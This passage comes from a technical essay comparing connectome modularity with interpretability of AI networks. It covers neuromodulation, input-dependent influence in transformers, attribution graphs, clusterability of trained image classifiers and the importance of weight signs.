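A defender of connectomics could reply that all these signals can be mapped. Chemical networks can become further layers of the graph, and a clustering program can analyze all the layers together. For example, Diao, Elliott and colleagues (2017), in *Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network*, mapped the neurons that respond to the hormones and modulators controlling the sequence of movements a developing fly uses to shed its old cuticle. These neurons formed layers of a hierarchy that governs the sequence. The chemical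 connections revealed functional groups, but the researchers also had to test what the neurons did.

In the worm, adding layers of signaling to the wiring has so far made the modules less distinct. When Bentley and colleagues added the monoamine network, modularity fell but stayed above that of randomized networks. If the monoamine connections are real, the lower score is more accurate, and the modules in the wiring looked sharper partly because those connections were missing.

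We are less certain that added layers improve predictions of activity, though the atlas provides indirect evidence. Randi and colleagues tried to predict which neurons tend to be active together in an unstimulated worm. Synapse counts did poorly, the simulation based on wiring did somewhat better, and the measured responses did best, especially when the researchers drove only six chosen neurons. The measured responses include peptide signals, but they also include the true signs, strengths and delays, so we can't credit the improvement to peptides alone.

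A direct test would add the peptide layer to a model and measure how much its predictions improve. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* illustrates a suitable method, which is to stimulate simulated neurons one at a time and compare the resulting map with the one from the atlas. The short-range peptide network has almost 14 times as many connections as the wiring, all of unknown sign and strength. With that many extra numbers to adjust, a model would fit its training data better even if the peptide connections were random. The test would therefore need a null model with a shuffled peptide layer, and would measure the improvement over that model on responses not used in training.

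A more basic difficulty is that an edge joins two neurons, whereas modulation often involves three. If neuron A releases a peptide that makes C respond more strongly to B, an edge from A to C is misleading, because A has no effect on C while B is silent. Instead, A's activity should change the weight of the edge from B to C. The equation with $m$ shows that this can be modeled in principle, but ordinary modularity and the n-cut require fixed weights. Researchers would have to produce a separate graph for each chemical state and divide each one into modules.

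### Which failures does this explain?

Extrasynaptic signals clearly contribute to the mismatch between wiring groups and signalling groups in the worm. They probably aren't the main cause, because Creamer's model did well without extra pathways and the wiring still predicted signalling poorly after most peptide release was removed. At least 4% of neuron pairs seem to depend on these signals, but nobody has established a maximum.

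Signals outside the mapped synapses can't explain why different algorithms, or repeated runs of the same one, divide a single connectome in different ways, because every run uses the same data. Missing pathways could make a partition wrong without making it unstable. Adding them may even make the results depend more on method, since the peptide network shows modules only after someone decides which edges to discard, and its size depends on how far peptides are assumed to diffuse.

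Modulation explains only some of the overlap between circuits. In the crab, modulators move neurons between rhythms, so some neurons that seem to belong to several circuits at once belong to them at different times. But in Shiu and colleagues' simulation, the sugar and water circuits share neurons without any modulation.

Chemical signals also do little to explain why dense maps of mammalian cortex show few boundaries. The density comes from ordinary connections, and adding other pathways could only increase it. Modulators might change which areas influence one another from moment to moment, but then a single partition would be wrong at some moments even if the map included every pathway.

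## Can influence in an AI network depart from its weights?

Every signal in an AI network follows connections stored with the network, and nothing drifts between units the way a peptide drifts between cells. Someone with the weights and the input can therefore calculate everything that happens inside. But we can't tell from the weight between two units how much one affects the other, because the effect can change with the input.

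Suppose an input $x$ reaches an output $y$ through several intermediate units, and $y$ simply adds up what it receives. The influence of $x$ on $y$ is the rate at which $y$ changes when $x$ changes slightly:

$$\frac{dy}{dx} = \sum_k v_k\, f'(z_k)\, w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight from $x$ to unit $k$, $v_k$ is the weight from unit $k$ to $y$, and $f'(z_k)$ is the slope of the activation function at $z_k$, the total that unit $k$ receives. Training fixes the weights, but the slopes depend on the network's input. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative totals with zero, has a slope of 1 when the total is positive and 0 when it is negative, so a unit with a negative total blocks its path.

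### Paths that cancel only on paper

The smallest example needs two intermediate units:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

The first unit receives $x$ with weight 1 and the second receives it with weight −1. Both pass their output to $y$ with weight 1, so $y$ is the absolute value of $x$. At $x = 3$ only the first unit is active, and raising $x$ raises $y$ at the same rate. At $x = -3$ only the second is active, and raising $x$ lowers $y$. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the results gives $1 - 1 = 0$, as if $x$ had no effect on $y$, but the paths never cancel because the two units are never active at the same time.

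*Visualizing Weights* describes this cancellation in InceptionV1. The paper studies how units in non-adjacent layers interact by multiplying the weight matrices between them, ignoring each activation function or replacing it with the closest linear one. The results, called expanded weights, are often useful. For example, unit 208 in the layer mixed3b gets its strongest inputs from units that distinguish black-and-white from color, and the expanded weights from one layer further back show that together these units detect an absence of color in the center.

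Expanded weights are misleading for unit 345 in the same layer, which detects boundaries between fine texture and smoother areas, whichever side the texture is on. Some of its inputs come from units that respond to texture on one side and are inhibited by texture on the other, and the preferred side varies between units. Unit 89 of the layer conv2d2, two layers back, strongly influences these intermediate units, but its expanded weights to unit 345 are close to zero. A researcher who read only the expanded weights would wrongly conclude that fine texture hardly matters to unit 345.

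The article suggests calculating the largest influence one unit can have on the other, calculating the influence for a particular image, or sorting the influences from many images into a few main cases. It doesn't estimate how many of the network's units have this problem.

### Attention and other multipliers

Most current language models are transformers, which represent a text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) with a list of numbers, or vector, for each. Attention heads move information between tokens. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, write the output of a head in a form equivalent to

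$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(x_i^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j\right)$$

The vector of token $j$ is $x_j$, and $h_i$ is what the head adds to token $i$. The four $W$ matrices contain learned weights. $W_O W_V$ determines what information moves, and the share $A_{ij}$ determines how much of it comes from token $j$. The softmax turns scores into shares by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so a larger share for one token leaves less for the others. If two tokens score 2 and 0, the first gets 88% of the attention. Adding a third token with a score of 4 reduces the first token's share to 12%, although neither its vector nor any weight has changed.

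Gated layers also multiply one calculated number by another. The output of unit $i$ is $h_i = g_i(x)\,v_i(x)$, where $v_i$ is a signal and $g_i$ is a gate, often between 0 and 1. An earlier unit can therefore influence $h_i$ by changing the signal or by changing the gate:

$$\frac{dh_i}{dx} = g_i\,\frac{dv_i}{dx} + v_i\,\frac{dg_i}{dx}$$

If a gate is near zero, the weights leading into the signal it controls have almost no effect. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) describes gates as essential to LSTM and GRU networks, two popular designs that process a sequence step by step. It contrasts them with attention, which often has a single focus because its shares are normalized, whereas gates can open or close for all units at once.

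Normalization makes a unit's influence depend on what all the others are doing. Before a transformer layer reads a token's vector, the network usually rescales it. Leaving out some learned constants, entry $i$ becomes

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries. If other units double the standard deviation, a contribution of a given size counts for about half as much. Elhage and colleagues left this step out of their simplified models, pointing out that it can be merged into the neighbouring weights except for a variable scaling. That scaling is the part that depends on the input.

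Some large models also divide a layer into many sub-networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token:

$$y = \sum_{e \in S(x)} p_e(x)\,E_e(x)$$

$S(x)$ is the chosen set, $E_e(x)$ is the output of expert $e$, and $p_e(x)$ is its share. If the router chooses two experts out of 64, the other 62 contribute nothing for that token, however large their weights. When two experts are nearly tied, a tiny change in the input can make the router switch from one to the other.

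### Connections between distant layers

In a simple layered network, a unit sends signals only to the next layer. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total for each token, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream:

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + F_\ell\left(x^{(\ell)}\right)$$

$F_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ computes. Because later layers read the same total, a unit in layer 2 can directly affect a unit in layer 30 even though the network stores no weight between them. Elhage and colleagues calculate a virtual weight for this pair by multiplying the weights the first unit uses to write to the stream by the weights the second uses to read from it. Apart from normalization, virtual weights are the same for every input.

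One unit's total influence on a distant unit also includes routes through the layers in between, whose effect varies with the input. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some units and attention heads clear information from the residual stream by adding its negative. If an intermediate unit clears the first unit's output for only some inputs, the first unit has no net effect on the second for those inputs, even though the virtual weight between them stays the same.

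The stream also has to carry signals from far more units than it has dimensions. An ordinary layer typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model there are 100 times as many earlier units as dimensions. The dimensions aren't natural nodes for a graph either, because rotating the stream, along with all the weight matrices that read from it or add to it, would change the weights on the graph's edges without changing the network's behavior.

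### Tracing influence for one input

Researchers can avoid much of this variation by studying one input at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, introduced a method for doing this. For a single prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, which shows how much each part of the calculation contributed to the next.

The nodes are artificial units called features. Ameisen and colleagues use them because the model's own units often respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. One likely reason for this mixing is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. The features belong to a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, which has millions of them and is trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's non-attention layers. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to recognizable concepts.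 Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and every later one.

The substitution is imperfect. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, the altered model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error terms that make up the difference. They also freeze the attention shares and the normalization denominators at the values the original model produced. The influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is then linear:

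$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the source, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the direct routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its total input.

This solves the problem of false cancellation. If we drew such a graph for the absolute-value network at $x = 3$, with its two ReLU units as the nodes, the first unit would contribute 3 to the output and the second wouldn't appear. At $x = -3$, the units would swap roles. Each graph is correct for its own input but omits the other path.

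Even for a short prompt, the graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the behavior explained by only 20%. Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by suppressing features in the original model. A feature's influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with its measured effect on other features. They also applied the same perturbations to the original model and the frozen version. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore useful for forming hypotheses about nearby steps, but much less reliable for predicting what a change will do many layers later.

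Claude's weights are private, so outsiders can't check its graphs. They can apply the method to models with public weights using software that Anthropic released and described in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which accepts images as well as text. The paper also freezes the attention shares and normalization factors.

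### What the graphs leave unexplained

Freezing attention makes the influences linear, but the graph then leaves out why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions an Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph traces the model's next word, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that earlier word. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph also doesn't show how the model identified the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

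Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. An attention score multiplies the vectors of two tokens, so if each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \left(v_i^{T}\, W_Q^{T} W_K\, v_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Feature $i$, with activity $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ in the residual stream, belongs to the token that receives information. Feature $j$, with activity $b_j$ and direction $v_j$, belongs to the token that supplies it. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each attention head contributes to each edge. In the "Sally" case, part of the score came from features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed these features from the "Sally" token, only for calculating attention in the relevant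 heads, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunts' names instead.

In another of their examples, Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Information from the word "banana" was important in both cases, but one set of heads attended to it when the color matched and another set when it didn't. Changing the color features in the calculation of attention was enough to turn a yes into a no. An ordinary edge from "banana", which adds all the heads together, wouldn't show which set of heads carried the information.

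Kamath and colleagues break down attention scores but not the competition between tokens that turns those scores into shares of attention, and they cannot automatically find the important reasons why a head did not attend elsewhere. They also replaced the transcoder with features of the residual stream, so the influences through ordinary layers are no longer linear and may apply only to a narrow range of prompts. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) offers another way to divide attention scores among features and calculates how much of each score is left over.

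The error terms are a more general gap. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so influence can't be traced back past them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a garbled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity can help explain an output. In Haiku, features for familiar people and facts suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model makes up an answer, a researcher may need to know why a "can't answer" feature was inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin.

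Finally, a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output using a different calculation from the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this on a small logical network whose workings the researchers already knew. The transcoder replaced a calculation of several steps with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same results. Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case in a language model, where features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced one another over several layers when each layer had its own transcoder. This reinforcement did not appear with a cross-layer transcoder. Cross-layer graphs are easier to read partly because they have fewer steps, but they may leave out steps that the model takes.

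### Is this like neuromodulation?

Several groups have compared input-dependent influence with neuromodulation, and some have designed networks around the idea. *Walking the Weight Manifold* (2025) asks what artificial systems could gain from an animal's ability to reuse one circuit in different behavioral states. *Visual Goal-Directed Meta-Learning with Contextual Planning Networks* (2021) describes a network that weakens a layer's weights using factors between 0 and 1 calculated from the input. In *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025), a second set of connections stands in for the modulator network and gates the ordinary connections. The gated network can recall memories in conditions where the ungated one fails.

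The comparison also applies to networks that nobody designed with modulation in mind. In the rate model with modulators, a connection's strength was $w_{ij}(m)$, where $m$ was the chemical state. In a transformer, the input $x$ has a similar role, so one set of weights has many effective connectivities. Edges that join only two nodes are again a problem. In the banana example, the color determines which heads carry information from "banana", and an edge between "banana" and its target cannot represent the color's effect.

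A neuromodulator can act for seconds or longer after its release, whereas a transformer recalculates its attention shares and gates for every token. Earlier text can still affect those calculations throughout a conversation, which loosely resembles a lasting state.

The more important difference for interpretability is that $x$ is known and $m$ usually isn't. Even the stimulation experiments in the worm left many pairs of neurons unmeasured and the variation between trials unexplained. For an AI network, standard software can calculate the influence of every earlier unit on a chosen unit in one backward pass, for any input. To find the effect of a larger change, such as silencing a unit, a researcher can make the change and run the network again. These calculations are exact for the network's own units, but not for a transcoder's features, which only approximate the network.

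### From one input to all of them

The remaining difficulty is to summarize all these connectivities. A network with 100 ReLU units has up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, combinations of active and inactive units, each with its own pattern of influence. Many of them never occur in practice, but the rest are still far too many to list. Any single number for a pair of units loses something, even in the absolute-value network:

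| Summary of the influence of $x$ on $y$ | Value | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Product of weights, added over paths | 0 | That $x$ matters at all |
| Average influence, if positive and negative inputs are equally common | 0 | That $x$ matters at all |
| Average size of the influence, ignoring sign | 1 | That the direction changes |
| Largest influence | 1 | The negative case |
| Separate values for $x > 0$ and $x < 0$ | 1 and −1 | Nothing, but larger networks have too many cases |

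Exact data therefore don't guarantee a good summary. The average is wrong here even if the researcher measures the influence perfectly for every input.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) splits the connections between transcoder features into a part that depends on the input and a part that doesn't. For a direct route through the residual stream, the input-dependent part is the source feature's activity, and the other part is a fixed virtual weight. Ameisen and colleagues compare a map of such fixed weights to a connectome of the replacement model. But millions of features share the stream, so nearly every pair has some virtual weight between them, and features that are never active together can have a large one. Such interference weights don't affect what the model does in practice.

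Ameisen and colleagues tried to remove the interference by weighting each virtual weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by how often and how strongly the two are active together:

$$V^{\text{new}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many inputs. For a feature involved in naming games, the new weighting removed many unrelated connections and kept the most sensible ones. But if feature $i$ always silences feature $j$, the two are never active together and the new weight is zero, however strong the inhibition. The "can't answer" features could lose important connections this way. The formula also leaves out influence that travels through attention.

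Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard interference as a central obstacle to explaining a model's behavior in general rather than one example at a time. They say that avoiding interference was their main reason for studying attribution graphs.

So far, summaries have worked best for narrow sets of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 connected to features for results ending in 5. Over the full range of text, they found most connections between features hard to understand.

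## How much of what is known about an AI network does its weight graph keep?

A researcher with an AI network's weights has far more information than any connectome contains, but loses much of it by turning the network into a graph. The graph that Filan and colleagues used in 2021 leaves out the biases and the signs of the weights, although neuroscientists work hard to recover the signs of connections in the fly's brain. The graph keeps the sizes of the weights, but these are partly arbitrary because different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function.

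### From weights to twelve groups

The main test network had four hidden layers of 256 units and read images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. With 784 input pixels and ten outputs, its graph has up to 1,818 nodes and about 400,000 edges. The graph omits any unit whose weights are all zero. The 1,034 biases are a tiny share of the network's numbers, but each sets a unit's threshold.

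The graph omits more of a convolutional network, the usual type for images, which applies the same small filters at every position. Each node is a channel, meaning the outputs of one filter at all positions. A small grid of weights connects each pair of channels in neighbouring layers, and the graph reduces this grid to one edge, whose weight is the sum of the grid's absolute values. For example, a three-by-three grid with a column of 1s, a column of 0s and a column of −1s detects vertical edges in an image, and its weight in the graph is 6. The same grid turned on its side detects horizontal edges, and a grid with 2/3 in every position blurs the image, but both also get a weight of 6. The graph also leaves out the input layer and the ordinary layers at the end of the network.

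To find groups, Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering. If $A$ is the matrix of edge weights and $D$ is a matrix with the nodes' degrees on its diagonal, the program calculates

$$L_{\text{norm}} = D^{-1}(D - A)$$

and finds the 12 eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. These give every node 12 coordinates, and nodes with strong connections to one another tend to end up close together. A standard program called k-means then sorts the points into 12 groups. Its result depends on random starting positions, so it runs from several and keeps the best.

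If training had no effect on how the weights were arranged, a network would score lower than all 50 of its shuffled copies about once in 51 tries.

### One graph for nine functions

The n-cut needs positive weights. A unit with weights of 1 and −1 would have a degree of zero, and the formula would divide by zero if that unit formed its own group. Taking absolute values avoids this. It is also reasonable because a strong inhibitory connection is as much an interaction between two units as a strong excitatory one. But without the signs, the graph can no longer show when two connections cancel.

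Compare two small networks, each with one input, two hidden units and one output:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x) \qquad\qquad y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(x)$$

The subtracting network always outputs zero, while the adding network outputs $2x$ for positive inputs. Both have the same unsigned graph, with four edges of weight 1, and so does the absolute-value network $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. The 16 possible sign combinations of the four weights produce nine different functions. Any method that uses only the unsigned graph must give all nine the same modules and the same score.

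In this respect the graph contains less information than a fly connectome with predicted signs.

### One function with several partitions

The opposite problem also occurs, because networks that compute the same function can have different graphs. For any positive number $c$,

$$\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$$

A researcher can therefore multiply a unit's bias and incoming weights by $c$, divide its outgoing weights by $c$, and get the same outputs. Each hidden unit has its own $c$, so in the MNIST network a researcher can choose 1,024 scaling factors freely without changing the outputs.

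These numbers can change the modules. One example is the chain $x \to h \to g \to y$, where $h$ and $g$ are hidden units, $y$ is the output, all weights are 1 and there are no biases. The best division into two groups is $\{x,h\}$ and $\{g,y\}$. One edge crosses the division and each group's degrees sum to 3, so the n-cut is $1/3 + 1/3 \approx 0.667$.

Now multiply the input of $h$ by 0.1 and its output by 10. The chain computes the same function, but its weights are 0.1, 10 and 1. The old division cuts the heaviest edge and scores 1.81. The best one now separates $x$ from everything else:

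$$\frac{0.1}{0.1} + \frac{0.1}{22.1} \approx 1.0045$$

So $h$ has moved from the input's group to the output's, although its role hasn't changed. Neuroscientists face a similar ambiguity between synapse strength and gain because they haven't measured the gain. In this network, the partition depends on an arbitrary choice even though every number is known.

Filan and colleagues noticed this problem when they trained some networks with an added penalty for poor clusterability. They point out that training could reduce the penalty by rescaling units, without really making the network more modular. So after each training step they rescaled every hidden unit to make the squares of its incoming weights and bias add up to 2. They describe this correction only for networks trained with the penalty.

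The correction gives both versions of the chain the same weights, about 1.41, 1.41 and 0.5, and puts $h$ back with $x$. But the target of 2 is a convention that the researchers chose to suit a common method of setting initial weights. If the squares had to add up to 100 instead, the weights would be 10, 10 and 0.01, and the best division would separate $y$ from the rest. Normalization makes the answer repeatable but doesn't guarantee that it's right.

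The problem is probably less severe in practice than in the chain, because training doesn't set these scales at random and some methods keep them within bounds. An L2 penalty discourages large squared weights, and is much larger for weights of 0.1, 10 and 1 than for weights of 1, 1 and 1. Many convolutional networks also use batch normalization, which standardizes each channel's output and then multiplies it by a learned factor. Filan and colleagues include both steps in the edge weights, so the scale of the original filter no longer matters. But smaller weights in the next layer can still offset a larger learned factor.

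### How modular were the networks?

Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the share of a group's edge weight that leaves the group, averaged over the groups. The five networks trained on MNIST without pruning or penalties had an average n-cut of 10.024, and their shuffled copies averaged 10.165. So on average about 84% of a group's edge weight left the group, compared with about 85% after shuffling. Each network scored lower than all of its shuffled copies, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck, but with that much weight leaving, the groups are hardly separate modules.

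Two common training methods made the difference larger: dropout, which silences randomly chosen units during training, and pruning, which set 90% of the weights to zero in this study. With both methods, the n-cut was 8.350, compared with 9.247 for the copies. This means that about 70% of edge weight left each group, compared with about 77% in the copies.

The table shows some of the results. CIFAR-10 is a set of small color photographs and ImageNet a much larger collection of photographs. VGG, ResNet and Inception are families of image-recognition networks. An L1 penalty discourages large absolute weights.

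| Network | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered, MNIST | 10.024 | 10.165 | 5 of 5 |
| Layered, MNIST, pruned | 8.880 | 9.183 | 5 of 5 |
| Layered, MNIST, dropout and pruned | 8.350 | 9.247 | 5 of 5 |
| Layered, MNIST, L1 penalty and pruned | 10.063 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST, pruned | 10.462 | 10.034 | 0 of 5 |
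| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 8.189 | 3.819 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout and pruned | 6.341 | 7.977 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.800 | 8.213 | 1 of 1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.125 | 4.185 | 1 of 1 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 2.906 | 2.938 | 0 of 1 (beat 99 of 100) |

All six ImageNet networks in the study had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. Inception-V3 had by far the lowest n-cut, but its copies scored almost as low. Its design uses parallel branches, which shuffling preserves, so nearly all of its modularity comes from the design rather than from training.

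Some of the other networks were much less modular than their shuffled copies. The shuffled copies of the L1 networks scored 2.72 on average, probably because the L1 penalty leaves a few large weights, and scattering these at random creates small groups with almost no outside connections. Comparing a network with its shuffled copies therefore doesn't isolate modules in the ordinary sense. Shuffling also changes each unit's total weight, so some of the difference may arise because training concentrated weight in certain units.

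These results are from 2021 and cover only image classifiers, most of them small. They don't show how modular a current language model is.

### Choices that change the result

Whether a network counts as modular can depend on how many groups it is divided into. When Filan and colleagues divided pruned layered networks into four, seven or ten groups, most of the networks had a lower n-cut, and so were more modular, than all 320 of their shuffled copies. With two groups, none of the 40 networks did. Those trained on MNIST without dropout had an n-cut of 0.333, compared with 0.330 for their copies.

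One possible explanation is that the program simply split the network by depth, with the input pixels and the first hidden layer in one group and all later layers in the other. If the remaining weights are all about the same size, a rough calculation gives this split an n-cut of about 0.34, which is close to the reported scores. Shuffling within layers would leave the split intact, so the trained networks and their shuffled copies would score about the same.

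Almost detached units cause a different problem. If eleven small groups have hardly any outside connections and the twelfth contains the rest of the network, the n-cut is close to zero although most of the network is undivided. The researchers retrained the networks where this happened, all of which had an L2 penalty. Retraining was sensible, but it means the reported averages for the L2 networks leave out some of the networks that training produced.

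Starting weights also affect how modular a trained network is. Before training, the researchers gave each hidden unit one of ten random tags, then strengthened connections between units with the same tag and weakened the others. After training and pruning on MNIST, these networks had an average n-cut of 5.750, compared with 8.880 for ordinary ones. Test accuracy was nearly the same, at 98.3% and 98.4%. The task alone evidently doesn't determine how modular the weight graph will be. The same method worked much less well on convolutional networks.

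There is some evidence that the task contributes to clusterability. Filan and colleagues trained networks on pairs of digits shown side by side. When the two digits always matched and the network had to name them, the pruned networks scored 8.923 and their shuffled copies 9.036. When the digits were unrelated and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, the scores were 8.460 and 9.181. The larger gap is what one would expect if separate units processed the two digits. But other networks became modular without any natural subtasks. Ten networks memorized random labels for 3,000 images of random noise, and all ten were more clusterable than every one of their shuffled copies, by about as much as networks trained on real images. Networks that failed to learn random labels for a larger set were not more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Clusterability therefore seems to come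 with learning, even when the task has no meaningful parts.

### Do the sizes of the weights matter?

The groups in a pruned network could come entirely from which connections remain. If so, a graph that recorded only whether each connection exists would be enough to find them. To test this, Filan and colleagues made a second set of copies by shuffling only the non-zero weights, which kept every remaining connection in place.

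These copies had lower n-cuts than fully shuffled ones, so the pattern of surviving connections helps create groups. The trained networks had even lower n-cuts in each of the representative cases shown, so the sizes of the weights contribute as well. For connectomes, this suggests that accurate synapse strengths could make the modules more distinct. The comparison can't show whether signs matter, because every graph in it lacks them.

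### What signs and magnitudes contribute

Research on compressing networks gives a better idea of what is lost with the signs. In 2019, Frankle and Carbin trained a network, removed its small weights, reset the remaining ones to their values before training, and trained it again. The pruned network learned well from those original values but poorly from new random ones. They called the pruned network with its original values a winning lottery ticket.

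Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, tested what made the original values special by replacing them with fresh random numbers, a reshuffled set of the originals, or a single size for every weight in a layer. All three replacements worked better when each weight kept its original sign. With the original signs, even the single size did as well as the original values.

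They also tested untrained networks, using an earlier training run only to decide which weights to keep. They kept the weights that had become large in that run without changing sign, and reset them to their initial values. On MNIST, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, the best such network reached 79%. Replacing each kept weight with a constant of the same sign raised this to 86%.

These experiments are good evidence that signs matter, but they don't show how much a trained network depends on its magnitudes. The networks tested used random starting magnitudes, which contain no information about the task. The magnitudes that training produced still had an influence, because they determined which weights to keep.

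Later work confirmed that networks can learn largely through the signs of their weights. In *Training highly effective connectivities within neural networks with randomly initialized, fixed weights* (2020), researchers trained small networks only by flipping signs, leaving all magnitudes at their random initial values. This worked about as well as ordinary training. *Bit-wise Training of Neural Network Weights* (2022) reports that a ResNet reached its normal accuracy when training could change only the sign and the next two binary digits of each weight.

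*Find A Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025) cites a conflicting result from a 2020 study, in which copying only a pruned network's signs to its original starting weights worked less well than copying the magnitudes too. Oh and colleagues attribute this to the normalization layers, whose scaling factors are almost always positive, so all their useful information is in their size. When they kept the trained scaling factors and randomized the other magnitudes, the network still trained to a solution close to the original. They then developed a training method that makes the signs and the pattern of surviving weights sufficient without the trained factors.

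These studies mostly show what signs could do if training used them, but ordinary training seems to change them little. Sakai and Ichikawa (2026), in *Sign Lock-In*, tracked the weights of a transformer and found that most kept their random initial sign. A weight must pass through zero to change sign, and few do. The effect was stronger in larger models, in tests that went beyond 10 billion weights. *AC/DC on a Budget* (2026) similarly found that most weights left in a pruned ResNet had settled on a sign by the end of an early warm-up phase. *Sign-In to the Lottery* (2025) proposes a method that makes sign changes easier when training sparse networks from scratch.

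Sakai and Ichikawa also looked for patterns in the signs of the weights in trained models, including a language model with 1.1 billion weights. By their statistical tests, the signs were almost indistinguishable from coin flips, while the magnitudes had enough structure to compress well. This could be used to defend the unsigned graph, because if the magnitudes hold whatever structure training created, a graph of magnitudes should be the right place to look for modules.

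The defence is only partly convincing. Signs can look random and still be indispensable, because training adjusts the magnitudes to fit the initial signs. In the example with two ReLU units, the magnitudes are the same whether the paths add or cancel. The magnitudes might show which units interact, but not what the interaction does. Sakai and Ichikawa say they did not analyze the signs' role in representation.

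Individual signs are often unimportant. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that flipping as many as 100,000 randomly chosen signs did not consistently reduce accuracy in many networks, though that would be only 0.4% of the signs in a network with 25 million weights. The paper proposes that changing the signs of large weights does far more damage. If so, the heaviest edges, which influence the n-cut most, are also the ones whose signs matter most.

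The signs of units' outputs also matter. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied these signs in image classifiers, counting an inactive ReLU unit as negative. Flipping 20% of the signs reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. When they instead randomized the size of every output but kept its original sign, ResNets remained 93% to 95% accurate. Simple layered networks lost more than 30 percentage points with three of four activation functions. The comparison is biased toward making signs look important, because the correct signs were imposed again at every layer, while the effects of flipped signs could spread. Even so, it suggests that a classifier depends heavily on the signs of its units' outputs. Those signs depend on the signs of the incoming weights and on the units' biases, and the unsigned graph contains neither.

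### Keeping the signs

Modularity can be extended to signed connections by scoring the positive and negative ones separately:

$$Q_{\pm} = \frac{L^{+}Q^{+} - L^{-}Q^{-}}{L^{+} + L^{-}}$$

$Q^{+}$ is the ordinary modularity of a partition, computed from positive edges only, and $L^{+}$ is the total weight of those edges. $Q^{-}$ and $L^{-}$ are the same quantities computed from the absolute weights of the negative edges. A partition scores well if positive connections mostly fall inside groups and negative ones mostly run between them.

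This score can distinguish the two ReLU networks. No partition of $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(x)$ scores above zero, while the best partition of $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$ scores 0.25. But that partition groups $x$ with the unit whose output is subtracted and $y$ with the unit whose output is added. This makes little functional sense, because the hidden units do the same job and differ only in how the output uses them.

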